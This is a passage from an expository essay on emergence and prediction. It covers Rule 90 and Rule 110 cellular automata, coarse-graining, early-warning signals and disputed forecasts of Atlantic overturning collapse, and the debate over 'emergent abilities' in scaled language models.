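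Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If we start with one black cell, the first few rows are:

```
step 0          1
step 1        1 0 1
step 2      1 0 0 0 1
step 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
step 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Over many steps this grows into an intricate figure of triangles within triangles, but there is a formula for every cell in it. The rule amounts to adding the two neighbours and keeping only the remainder after division by 2. If we add without taking remainders, the number in each cell counts the routes to it from the starting cell, where a route is a series of t moves, each one place to the left or right. To end up x places to the right of the start, a route must include (t + x)/2 moves to the right. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient

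C(t, (t + x)/2),

the number of ways to choose which of the t moves go right. The cell is black if this number is odd and white if it is even. If t + x is odd, no route reaches the cell, so it is white.

A theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas also gives a quick way to tell whether a binomial coefficient is odd. It implies that C(n, k) is odd exactly when, in binary, n has a 1 everywhere that k has a 1. For the cell 40 places to the right after 1,000 steps, n is 1,000, or 1111101000 in binary, and k is 520, or 1000001000. Both 1s in k match 1s in n, so the cell is black. Two places further right, k is 521, which ends in a 1 where n has a 0, so that cell is white. Filling in the whole figure up to this row would require computing about a million cells.

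The formula also works for other starting rows. We can work out the effect of each black starting cell on its own, and a later cell is black if an odd number of those starting cells would each have made it black. The colour of a cell under Rule 90 is therefore not weakly emergent, although someone who had seen only the picture might well think it was.

### Rule 110 and P-completeness

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. Nobody knows a formula for Rule 110 comparable to the one for Rule 90, although the rule looks no more complicated. In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*, Cook proved Wolfram's conjecture that Rule 110 can perform universal computation, which means that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer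 can.

The best evidence that Rule 110 has no great shortcut comes from computational complexity theory. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Predicting Rule 110 is in P, because finding one cell after t steps by running the system takes roughly t² updates. The class NC contains the problems that many processors working at once can solve far faster, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC, because each processor can apply the formula to a different starting cell, and the processors can then combine their answers in pairs.

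A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, showed that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Their proof shows that Rule 110 can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, without slowing it down too much. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains that a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P, so P would equal NC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods. Someone who could predict Rule 110 the way we can predict Rule 90 would therefore have shown that no problem in P needs to be solved step by step.

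Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different, but the argument has to take this as an assumption. (It is a separate question from the more famous one of whether P equals NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described as open in December 2026.)

Even with the assumption, P-completeness does not establish irreducibility. It rules out a very large speedup from a general method, but it allows smaller ones that could still be substantial. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* studies simple fluid models in which particles hop and collide on a grid. Using a stronger argument and a different unproved assumption, it shows that no parallel method can predict t steps in time that grows more slowly than about the square root of t. This does not rule out a method that takes roughly a thousand parallel steps instead of a million.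 *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes P-complete automata designed to be slow, including one that takes n² steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. If you know that a starting row encodes such a machine, you can run the machine directly in far fewer steps.

P-completeness concerns the hardest starting rows, and others can be easy to predict. Under Rule 110, for example, a completely white row stays white, so its future can be predicted without running the system.

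Universality, also called Turing-completeness, doesn't imply that predicting an automaton requires simulating every step. A universal automaton can be so inefficient that its computation makes little progress in any given number of steps. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) constructs universal automata of this kind, whose prediction problems are not P-complete unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different are the same. Before Neary and Woods, the known ways for Rule 110 to imitate a Turing machine were exponentially slow, so nobody could rule out that Rule 110 was like this too. People often infer too much from universality. For example, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, says that because Rule 110 is Turing-complete, finding a cell in a later row requires simulating every step "in sequence, without shortcuts".

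We probably can't infer much from the fact that nobody has found a shortcut, if that is the only evidence. In bipartite matching, the task is to pair everyone off, if possible, given equal numbers of men and women and a list of who is willing to date whom. Researchers had wondered since the 1980s whether this problem was in NC. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, reports that five researchers showed in June 2026 that it is. Nobody had proved matching to be P-complete, so this result does not undermine the one about Rule 110. But it shows that a fast parallel method can go undiscovered for decades.

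Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no further shortcut exists. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for splitting a signal into frequencies, takes about N log N operations for N data points. Nobody improved on that growth rate between the 1960s and October 2026, when OpenAI published a very slightly better one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a proof OpenAI released in November 2026 that about N√(log N) linear operations are enough and that no method can do much better. Showing that Rule 110 is irreducible in Wolfram's sense would require a result like the second half of this proof.

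### Predicting the large scale without the detail

Forecasters rarely need to know the state of every part. In a short paper of 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether automata that are hard to predict in detail might be easier to predict on a larger scale. They gave a fuller account in 2006. Their method, called coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with a single cell, which loses some information. They then look for a new rule g that predicts the blocks correctly. If P(x) is the colour that replaces block x, and fᴺ gives the middle one of three neighbouring blocks after N steps of the original rule, the condition is

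P(fᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for all possible blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. In other words, running the original and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

Rule 146 makes a cell black only if the cell and its two neighbours were all black, or if exactly one of the three was black and it was a neighbour. The resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and counted a group as black only if all three cells were black. The groups then follow Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. This works because, under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, so solid black runs lose one cell at each end at every step. If the longest black run in a row is 3,000 cells long, we can predict that no three neighbouring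 cells will all be black after 1,500 steps, without knowing the rest of the row. By Bedau's definition, that fact is not weakly emergent, though finer details of the same row may be.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the rules obtained from these by swapping left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether something deeper prevented them from coarse-graining these rules, but suspected they had only lacked computing power.

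A rule counts as coarse-grained even if the new rule is as hard to predict as the old one, or if the result is trivial, so it doesn't follow that all 240 rules are easy to predict on a large scale. Rule 110 is an example of both. With blocks of six cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks, and the resulting automaton is about as complicated as the original. They could also reduce Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns everything white, by making the block 01010 black and all other blocks white. This predicts only that 01010 will never appear after the start, because Rule 110 cannot produce it. They still describe this as predictable, "however trivial".

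Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. They found 56 new coarse-grainings that turn one of the 256 rules into another, all using blocks of five or six cells. There is still no known way to prove that a search has found them all.

Researchers can also find large-scale regularities by watching many runs. Bedau points out that most random starting patterns in Life soon produce a glider. Nobody knows how to derive the exact proportion from the rule, but anyone can measure it and use it to forecast what the next random pattern will probably do.

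In another of Bedau's examples, researchers made a similar forecast before running the experiment. Norman Packard had built a model in which creatures search for food, reproduce and pass on their genes with mutations. Earlier runs had shown that the population did best with a mutation rate at or just below the range from 0.001 to 0.01. With much less mutation the genes hardly changed, and with much more the population kept losing useful ones. Bedau and his colleagues reasoned that if the mutation rate could itself evolve, it would fall into this range, and it did. They also expected the creatures to need more mutation after losing everything they had learned. When the experimenters scrambled all the genes that controlled behaviour, the mutation rate rose sharply and later fell again. Bedau counts these changes as weakly emergent because nobody could derive them from the model's rules except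 by simulation. Yet he and his colleagues predicted their direction by reasoning about the population as a whole, much as Mendeleev predicted germanium's density without deriving it from atoms.

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that the definition of weak emergence should include some kind of regularity. Bedau's version applies to countless arbitrary arrangements of cells that nobody would care about, and he accepts this. Berenstain adds the requirement that the macrostates be algorithmically compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a complete list can capture them. This would probably exclude most of the arbitrary arrangements.

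### Chaos and undecidability

A chaotic system can still have a shortcut, though people often confuse chaos with the lack of one. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow large. Suppose a system's state is a number between 0 and 1, and at each step we multiply it by ten and drop the whole-number part. A start of 0.314159… becomes 0.14159…, then 0.4159…, and so on. This is chaotic because any error in the starting number becomes ten times larger at every step. Someone who measures the start to six decimal places knows nothing about the state after six steps. But given the exact starting number, we can find the state after a million steps without computing the steps in between, by removing the first million decimal digits.

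With Rule 110, we can know the starting row exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, but we still have to compute the later rows. More precise measurements would improve predictions in the multiplication example but not for Rule 110, where only a faster computer or a better method would help. Bedau treats chaos as only one source of weak emergence.

Chaos is also hard to demonstrate. Achim Stephan's example is from November 1989, when an improvised answer at a press conference in East Berlin led to the opening of the Wall. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, replies that a striking story is not evidence of chaos in the technical sense. To show that a society is chaotic, one would need equations that describe it adequately and are sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. Researchers disagree about whether even stock markets are chaotic.

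Undecidability is a separate problem. A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Bedau notes that a universal computer can be built in the Game of Life, so no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. But any question about a particular step can be answered by running the system that far. Undecidability arises only for questions with no time limit, and even these can still be answered for some patterns, such as the R pentomino.

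Griffeath and Moore, in *Life Without Death is P-complete*, distinguish the two kinds of question. They study a version of Life in which cells never die. Predicting it for a limited time is P-complete, while its long-term behaviour on a repeating background is undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld use "irreducible" and "undecidable" interchangeably in their 2006 paper, for lack of a better choice. This is risky, because a system can have one property without the other. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* describes automata that are universal, and so raise undecidable questions, but whose behaviour over a limited time is probably easier to predict than that of Rule 110.

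A system that always settles down can still be hard to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies "freezing" automata, in which cells can change in only one direction, so the whole system soon stops changing. Running such a system until it stops shows how it ends up. But for one of these rules, in which cells follow the majority of their neighbours, prediction is P-complete on a two-dimensional grid, though much easier in a single row.

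### Does a simulation count as a prediction?

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling described a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Two types of people are scattered at random on a grid, and anyone with too many neighbours of the other type moves. Even if people move only when more than, say, 70 percent of their neighbours are of the other type, the grid usually separates into areas dominated by one type or the other. No individual's preferences require this result, and Schelling wrote that there was "no simple correspondence" between individual incentives and collective results. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out exactly where the areas will form is to run the model.

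Bedau wondered whether simulating a weakly emergent state counts as predicting it, since whoever runs the simulation learns about the state by watching it develop. He says that some people might agree with the philosopher M. A. Stone "that it is no prediction at all". Lohse replies that if a real neighbourhood resembled Schelling's model in all relevant respects, a computer could show in seconds what would happen there over many years, and so forecast the pattern before it occurred. Denying that this is prediction would also rule out much of what scientists call prediction.

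Lohse is right about this, though he disagrees with Bedau less than he suggests. In the same article, Bedau says that anyone who has the rule and all the external conditions can in principle predict the system with complete certainty. He doubts whether "prediction" is the right word for this. A simulation is a deduction, since every step follows from the one before, and it is also a prediction if it finishes before the event it simulates. Lohse grants that Schelling's model has a kind of "non-deducibility", but only a shorter deduction is missing.

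His reply only works if the simulation runs faster than the system. That is easy when the system is a neighbourhood. If the system is a program running on the fastest available computer, and there is no shortcut, nobody can know the result before the program produces it. This is close to Popper's argument that a calculating machine cannot predict its own future results.

The forecaster also needs to know the external conditions. If people in the model move in a random order, two runs from the same start can produce different maps. A single simulation shows one way the neighbourhood might develop, and many simulations show which features are common to most runs. A forecaster can then be fairly confident that the neighbourhood will become segregated, but much less confident about which streets will belong to which group.

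The dispute matters for accounts that define emergence by the need to simulate. Stephan discusses diachronic structure emergence, which concerns the formation of new structures over time. *Strong Emergence and Freedom*, a comment on his work, objects that being unpredictable except by simulation is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The automata suggest why this might be true. Rule 90 turns one black cell into nested triangles, which is a new structure if anything in an automaton is, but a formula gives the pattern without simulation. The colour of one cell after a million steps of Rule 110 may be impossible to find without simulation, but the colour of one cell is not a new structure. Stephan could avoid both examples by including unpredictability in his definition of emergence, but then the definition would no longer help identify which structures are new.

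### How a state was reached

In *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence* (2008), the philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that weak emergence depends on a state's history, so two states can be exactly alike even though only one is weakly emergent.

Suppose someone places a single glider on an empty grid in the Game of Life. We can predict when it will reach a certain position without running a simulation, because a glider moves one cell every four steps. Now suppose an R pentomino on another grid produces a glider that later passes through the same position. The two gliders consist of the same five cells in the same arrangement. But as far as anyone knows, the only way to derive the second glider's arrival from the R pentomino is to run the pattern until the glider appears. If so, only the second glider's arrival is weakly emergent.

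Humphreys concludes that weak emergence applies to particular occurrences of a state and not to kinds of state. So although Bedau defines weak emergence by what follows from the parts, his definition has to include the system's history. To know whether a pattern is weakly emergent, we need to know the state it started from as well as the pattern and the rule. Organisational unpredictability is different, because whether we can deduce that water is liquid from its molecules and their arrangement does not depend on whether the water came from a melted glacier or a burning gas.

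## Forecasting a qualitative change in a dynamical system

If you stand a plastic ruler on end and press down gently, it stays straight. If you press harder, at some point it bows to one side. The plastic and the laws of mechanics haven't changed, but the ruler now rests in a shape it could not hold under the lighter load. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's long-run states as a parameter (here the load) crosses a critical value. A forecaster who knows the system's equation can find many bifurcations with a little algebra and no simulation, but otherwise must look for signs in the system's present behaviour.

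### One resting state becomes three

A simple equation that behaves roughly like the ruler is

dx/dt = rx − x³.

Here x is how far the middle of the ruler is from its straight position, positive to the right and negative to the left. The derivative dx/dt is how fast x changes. The parameter r rises with the load and reaches zero at the critical load. The system is at rest where dx/dt = 0, which means x(r − x²) = 0, so either x = 0 or x² = r.

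When r is below zero, no real x satisfies x² = r, so the only resting state is x = 0. It is stable, because both terms push x back towards zero. When r is above zero, there are two more resting states, at +√r and −√r. A small displacement from zero grows, because rx is larger than x³ when x is small. It stops growing when x reaches one of the new states. The straight position is still a resting state but is unstable, and the two bowed positions are stable. At r = 0.04, for example, x settles at 0.2 or −0.2.

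Anyone with the equation could deduce the bowed states before r passed zero. The equation does not determine whether the ruler will bow left or right, because it is symmetric between them. A tiny nudge near the threshold determines the direction, even though the system is not chaotic.

### Rueger on novelty

In *Physical Emergence, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2000), the philosopher Alexander Rueger used bifurcations to define novelty precisely. He compares a system with an earlier version of itself that differs only in the value of one parameter. A later behaviour is novel if the earlier system lacked it and the two phase portraits are topologically inequivalent. A phase portrait is a map of all the paths the system can take through its possible states, and two portraits are inequivalent if no continuous deformation turns one into the other. A portrait with one resting state cannot be deformed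 into one with three, so bowing is novel relative to staying straight. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.2 only moves the bowed states from about ±0.32 to ±0.45, so on this account the change is resultant.

Rueger's own example is the van der Pol oscillator, which engineers can build as an electrical circuit:

x″ − η(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0,

where x′ is the rate of change of x, and x″ is the rate of change of x′. If η is zero, the system keeps swinging at whatever size of swing it started with. If η is even slightly above zero, small swings grow and large ones shrink, until the system settles into the same cycle from any start except complete rest. Researchers used this equation early on as a model of the heartbeat. Rueger also calls the cycle irreducible, because one cannot describe it by adding small corrections to the solution for η = 0. The corrections work for a while, but one of them keeps growing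 with time, so the description eventually fails however small η is.

The cycle follows from the equation, so this is not irreducibility in Broad's sense, and Rueger describes his account as one of weak emergence (though not Bedau's kind). The account offers an answer to Nagel's puzzle about the square standing on its corner, because it gives a test for whether two behaviours differ in kind that does not depend on what anyone knows or finds surprising. But the test ignores how large the change is. At r = 0.0001 the bowed states count as novel, even though they are only 0.01 away from straight, which nobody would notice. If a shelf sags ten times as far under a heavier load, without a bifurcation, the change does not count as novel.

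### Critical slowing down

Suppose a forecaster can watch x but does not know r or the equation. While r is below zero and x is small, x³ is tiny compared with rx, so dx/dt is approximately −|r|x and a displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−|r|t). It falls to 37% of its initial size in one unit of time at r = −1, but takes ten units at r = −0.1. Researchers call this slower recovery near the threshold critical slowing down.

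The forecaster need not disturb the system to see this, because most systems receive small random kicks all the time. Suppose the kicks have strength s, meaning that they add s² to the variance of x in each unit of time, and let V be that variance. Over a short time dt, recovery multiplies x by 1 − |r|dt, which lowers V by about 2|r|V dt, and the kicks raise V by s² dt. These balance when

V = s²/(2|r|).

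After one unit of time, a fraction e^(−|r|) of any displacement remains, and the kicks that arrive in between are independent of that displacement. The correlation between x now and x one unit later is therefore e^(−|r|). As r moves from −1 to −0.1, the variance rises from 0.5s² to 5s² and the correlation from 0.37 to 0.90.

The variance formula gives infinity at r = 0, but the approximation fails before that point because the fluctuations become large enough for x³ to matter. Slow fluctuations also make the signal harder to measure, since two strongly correlated readings contain little more information than one.

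### A warning in a simulated ocean

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface of the Atlantic and returns cold water south at depth. It depends on dense, salty water sinking in the far north. Fresh water from melting ice makes the surface water lighter, which can weaken the sinking. A weaker circulation brings less salt north, which weakens the sinking further. Climate scientists worry that this feedback could cause the AMOC to collapse.

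Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, tested for critical slowing down by adding fresh water to the ocean in a full climate model until the AMOC collapsed. Variance and correlation rose beforehand, giving up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The strength of the evidence also depended on latitude. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, notes that variance and correlation did not rise at the same latitudes, and that in some other models the strength of the AMOC gives no warning before it collapses. Continuous monitoring of the real Atlantic began only in 2004.

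### The disputed date of an Atlantic collapse

To get a longer record, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020. They took the temperature of a region south of Greenland, where a weaker AMOC should cause relative cooling, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They then fitted the equation

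dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ)dt + σdB,

where X stands for the strength of the AMOC, A and m are constants, and σdB represents random kicks. While λ is negative, there is a stable resting state at m + √(|λ|/A) and an unstable one the same distance below m. As λ rises to zero, the two states meet and vanish, and X falls. This is called a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. They assumed that λ began to rise at a constant rate in 1924, and estimated that it would reach zero in 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

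An April 2023 preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen estimated a collapse in 2057, with an interval of 2034 to 2128. The version the journal first published had an interval of 2025 to 2095. In *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), a note on their updated code, they explained that fixing one error changed the date by eight years, and the journal published an *Author Correction* (2025). These changes are small for a forecast of this kind. Using a record with the global average subtracted once instead of twice made a larger difference, moving the estimate to 2123, with an interval of 2075 to 2288. *Machine-learning prediction of tipping with applications to the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation* (Panahi, Kong and colleagues, 2024) used a different method and put a potential collapse between 2040 and 2065, similar to the mid-century estimates.

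Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the fold-fitting method on artificial data from a linear system that could not collapse, and the method produced a collapse date every time. They then applied it to three sets of sea surface temperatures, with several ways of measuring the AMOC from them, and the dates ranged from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700. In some cases almost a quarter of the results were infinite, meaning no collapse.

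*Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026) replaces the squared term with a more general cubic expression, which allows a collapse but does not require one. The cubic version fits the record at least as well, even after standard corrections for its extra flexibility, and its best fit is a smooth weakening with no collapse. The paper then applies the original method to 1,000 artificial records generated from this fit. The method predicts collapses mostly around the middle of this century, even though the model that generated the records has none.

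They also found that the confidence interval is too narrow even if the fold equation is right. The original fit penalises small values of A, and without that penalty the interval runs from 2042 to 2834. In simulations where the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals were at least as early as the published one, so they ended by 2109.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had said that their results assumed the model was approximately correct, and that the uncertainty would be larger if other mechanisms were involved. The tests with artificial data show how much that assumption matters, because the method gave collapse dates even for records with no collapse to come. The date it gives for the real record therefore cannot show that a collapse is coming. None of this shows that the AMOC is safe, and Morr and colleagues say explicitly that they do not dispute that a collapse is possible.

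The critics have been more favourable to the underlying warning signal than to the date. Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that rising correlation is much less sensitive to these problems, and that the evidence for a loss of stability remains significant across several records. But when 61 experts met in June 2026, they broadly agreed that such signals were not yet fit for real-world use, even for detecting that a threshold is near. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that false positives were a major concern. The experts also agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the climate warms, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened.

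### When the signal fails

Random kicks can cause a collapse before the threshold. In the fold equation, a run of kicks in the same direction may push X past the unstable state while the stable state still exists. This can happen even if λ never changes, in which case variance and correlation give no sign of it. With the values that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted, 50 years of data are enough to detect the rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold. From about 20 years before the threshold, the average wait for a random collapse is less than 50 years, so the system may well collapse before reaching it.

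*Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) mentions a set of ten climate simulations in which the AMOC collapsed in only two, and attributes the difference to the model's internal variability. Even someone with a perfect model could then forecast only the probability of collapse, and ten runs give a rough estimate of it.

Fast forcing may also tip a system by moving its stable state faster than the system can follow, so that the system ends up on the wrong side of the unstable state. Similarly, if you carry a ball in a shallow bowl, the ball stays in when you move slowly but rolls out when you jerk the bowl sideways, even though the bowl keeps its shape. Critical slowing down may give no warning of this kind of change, because its calculation assumes that the parameter changes slowly enough for the fluctuations to settle.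 SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), a release from Utrecht University, suggests that the AMOC may have no fixed temperature threshold, because the speed of warming could determine whether it survives.

*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) describes 50,000 simulated collapses in which bifurcations, random kicks and fast forcing could all contribute. The standard warning signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Until shortly before the event, runs that would collapse were statistically indistinguishable from runs that would not.

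Some abrupt changes involve no bifurcation. A chemical spill can kill the fish in a stable lake without the fish population first becoming slower to recover from small disturbances.

False alarms arise because variance and correlation can rise for other reasons. If s² increases tenfold, so does the variance, even when r stays the same. Checking the correlation helps, since it equals e^(−|r|) and so does not depend on s. But the correlation will also rise if the kicks become more persistent, for example if cold winters come in runs. Ben-Yami and colleagues found that the variance in the temperature record behind the 2065 estimate rises partly because its compilers filled gaps with a method that damped the fluctuations where readings were scarce, mostly in the early decades. 75% of the artificial records that Morr and colleagues generated from their smooth weakening passed the original test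 for raised variance and correlation.

### That, when and what

A forecaster may want to know whether a change is near, when it will come, or what the system will do afterwards. Each question requires different knowledge.

One can forecast *that* a change is near without knowing the equation, but one needs a long record of a suitable variable and good reason to think that the random kicks and the measurements have not changed in character. A rise in correlation is evidence only that the system has become less stable, and the system will never reach the threshold if r stops at −0.1.

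Knowledge of the particular system can supply other signs. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) found that the statistical signals before a simulated collapse depended on the period they analysed. They proposed watching for a minimum in the fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) ran another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream shifted 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. These signs are less likely than a rise in variance to have an unrelated cause, but they depend on the model representing the ocean accurately.

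Forecasting *when* the change will happen also requires knowing the type of bifurcation and how the parameter will move. Suppose the rate of recovery has halved over 100 years while the parameter has moved steadily. In the ruler equation, the rate is proportional to the remaining distance |r|, so half the distance is left and the threshold is another 100 years away. In the fold equation, the rate is proportional to √|λ|, so only a quarter of the distance is left and the threshold is about 33 years away. Both dates assume that the parameter will keep moving at the same pace, which for the AMOC depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit.

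To forecast *what* will follow, one needs an equation that holds far from the present state, or experience of an earlier case. For example, the ruler equation and dx/dt = rx + x³ − x⁵ both reduce to rx when r is below zero and x is small. Small fluctuations around zero therefore have the same variance and correlation in both, and no record of them, however long, would distinguish the two equations. Yet just past the threshold, at r = 0.01, the ruler equation settles at ±0.1, while the other jumps to about ±1.

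The fold equation contains no collapsed state, so X falls towards minus infinity once λ passes zero. Lohmann shows why this matters in a simple model with two northern regions where water can sink. Depending on the conditions, sinking may stop in one region or in both, and it is hard to tell which is coming because variance and correlation behave so differently from one variable to another. Climate scientists who want to know what a full collapse would do to temperatures in Europe therefore simulate one from the physics.

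## What "emergent ability" means in language models

Developers often train several language models that differ mainly in scale, meaning the number of parameters and the amount of computation used in training. Scale plays the role that load played for the ruler, and one can ask whether increasing it gradually ever produces a new kind of behaviour. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued that it does. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they add that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating a scaling law from the smaller models. On a graph against scale, the score stays close to the level of random guessing up to some threshold and then rises well above that level.

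The best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI described in 2020. With 6 billion parameters, GPT-3 got about 1% of the sums right. With 13 billion it got 8%, and with 175 billion it got 80%. (The best models have long since stopped finding such sums difficult.)

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) use this example to point out that developers can forecast a language model's overall loss from its scale very accurately, but cannot forecast which specific things it will be able to do. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days. Models read and write text in units called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a few digits. If one token in a million belongs to the answer to a three-digit sum, a model could go from guessing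 these tokens to getting them all right while its average loss fell by less than a hundred-thousandth.

They also point out that a model may have an ability before anyone knows about it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that it would discuss any topic if given the right inputs. In this case, as with the splitting of uranium nuclei, the discovery came late.

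Researchers had already used "emergent" for neural networks in a sense unrelated to scale. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield wrote that useful computations can emerge as collective properties of many simple units. In this older sense, an ability is emergent if a network learned it and nobody designed it. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) find that people still use the word for whatever a model picks up while it learns to predict text. A model that gets steadily better at grammar as it grows has an emergent ability in the older sense but not in Wei and colleagues' sense. Their list of emergent abilities includes a method for adding eight-digit numbers that helps only models with at least 40 million parameters. That method isn't emergent in the older sense, because researchers trained the models specifically to write out the intermediate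 steps.

### Smaller models are not parts of larger ones

Wei and colleagues trace their idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's essay *More Is Different* (1972), which is about how large collections of particles behave. But their definition does not mention parts. Under it, an ability is emergent if a larger model's score is far from the score predicted by extending the curve of smaller models' scores. This is very close to Henle's definition, which also compares a new case with the simplest theory that fits the earlier ones. Here the smaller models' scores are the evidence, and the rule for extending the curve is the theory.

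Broad asked instead whether one can deduce the properties of a whole from its own constituents and their arrangement. A GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters is a separate, smaller whole that OpenAI trained on its own, not a constituent of the one with 175 billion. The constituents of a language model are its artificial neurons, simple units that add up weighted signals and pass on the result. Most of the parameters are the weights that connect these neurons.

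A jump in the scores therefore doesn't show that an ability can't be derived from the network. Someone with all the parameters can run the network's computation on 348 + 275 and deduce how likely the model is to answer 623. There are only 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so repeating this for every pair would give the model's exact score on all of them. Simulation may be the only way to derive the score, which would make it weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, but the same would be true if the ability had improved smoothly.

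Forecasts from smaller models can fail. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the network's design or the way they had trained it might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. Google later scored well above chance with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, without making those changes. The simplest extrapolation from the earlier chance scores, a flat line, would have missed this improvement.

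Whether an ability meets the definition also depends on which models people have trained, because "smaller models lack it" may stop being true once someone trains a better small model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, but PaLM with only 62 billion did better. They suggest better training data as one possible reason. Researchers first found that training a model to follow instructions worked only above 68 billion parameters, but others soon achieved something similar with 11 billion.

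### Ten tokens in a row

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of the reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and each token is independently right with probability p. If researchers give credit only when the whole answer is right, the expected score is p¹⁰.

| Probability that each token is right | Average number of tokens right | Whole answer right |
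|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A model can therefore get much better at the task with almost no effect on its score, and then gain most of the available marks from a fairly small further improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with scaling laws. They suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, according to

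loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of the right token is then p = e^(−loss), and the probability that all L tokens of an answer are right is p^L. Every step is smooth, but for large L the last curve looks like a sudden jump.

We can apply the same reasoning to GPT-3's addition. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the cube roots of 1%, 8% and 80% give the chance of getting a single digit right, which is about 22%, 43% and 93%. This chance rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling from 13 to 175 billion. On this rough calculation, single-digit accuracy improves more slowly during the supposed jump than before it. The jump looks sudden partly because there was no model of intermediate size.

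Multiple-choice tests can have a similar effect without any long answers. Under the usual rule, a model scores 1 if it gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If there are two options and the probability of the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24.

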